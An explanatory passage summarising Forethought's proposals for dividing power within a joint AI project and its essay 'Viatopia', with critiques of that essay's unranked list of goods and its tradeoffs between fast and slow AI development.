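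A joint project would avoid some of the competition but create one extremely powerful organisation. If its board controlled superintelligent AI, the board could become a world government that nobody voted for. Forethought therefore prefers arrangements that divide power within the project, for example between several democracies or several companies. That would give more people a veto, which might protect against a coup but also delay shutting down a dangerous system.

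### Viatopia

These measures are meant to keep good options open without deciding what the best future is. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this aim as reaching a "viatopia", an intermediate stage at which society is heading for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The essay compares this to people lost in the wilderness climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might look like.

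The essay contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look dystopian to later readers. The other approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The essay argues that this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once, for example on whether to develop AI quickly to cure diseases or slowly to be safe.

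The essay describes a viatopia using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might similarly want wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war, whatever future it was aiming for. The essay adds conditions that should help the society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time, and calls the list provisional.

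Wealth, technology and freedom from catastrophe are useful for any goal, so they help a dictator as much as a democracy. A society that built these up first and postponed the conditions for good decisions could therefore make a bad ruler harder to remove. The conditions for good decisions can also conflict with each other. According to the essay, the institutions of a viatopia should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but any mistake in their design would then be hard to correct too.

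The list also doesn't rank its items, so viatopians face much the same difficulty as the piecemeal engineers. Faster AI development might bring wealth and knowledge sooner, while slower development might lower the risk of catastrophe and give people more time to reflect. All four are on the list, so a government choosing a pace would still have to decide how much of one to give up for another.
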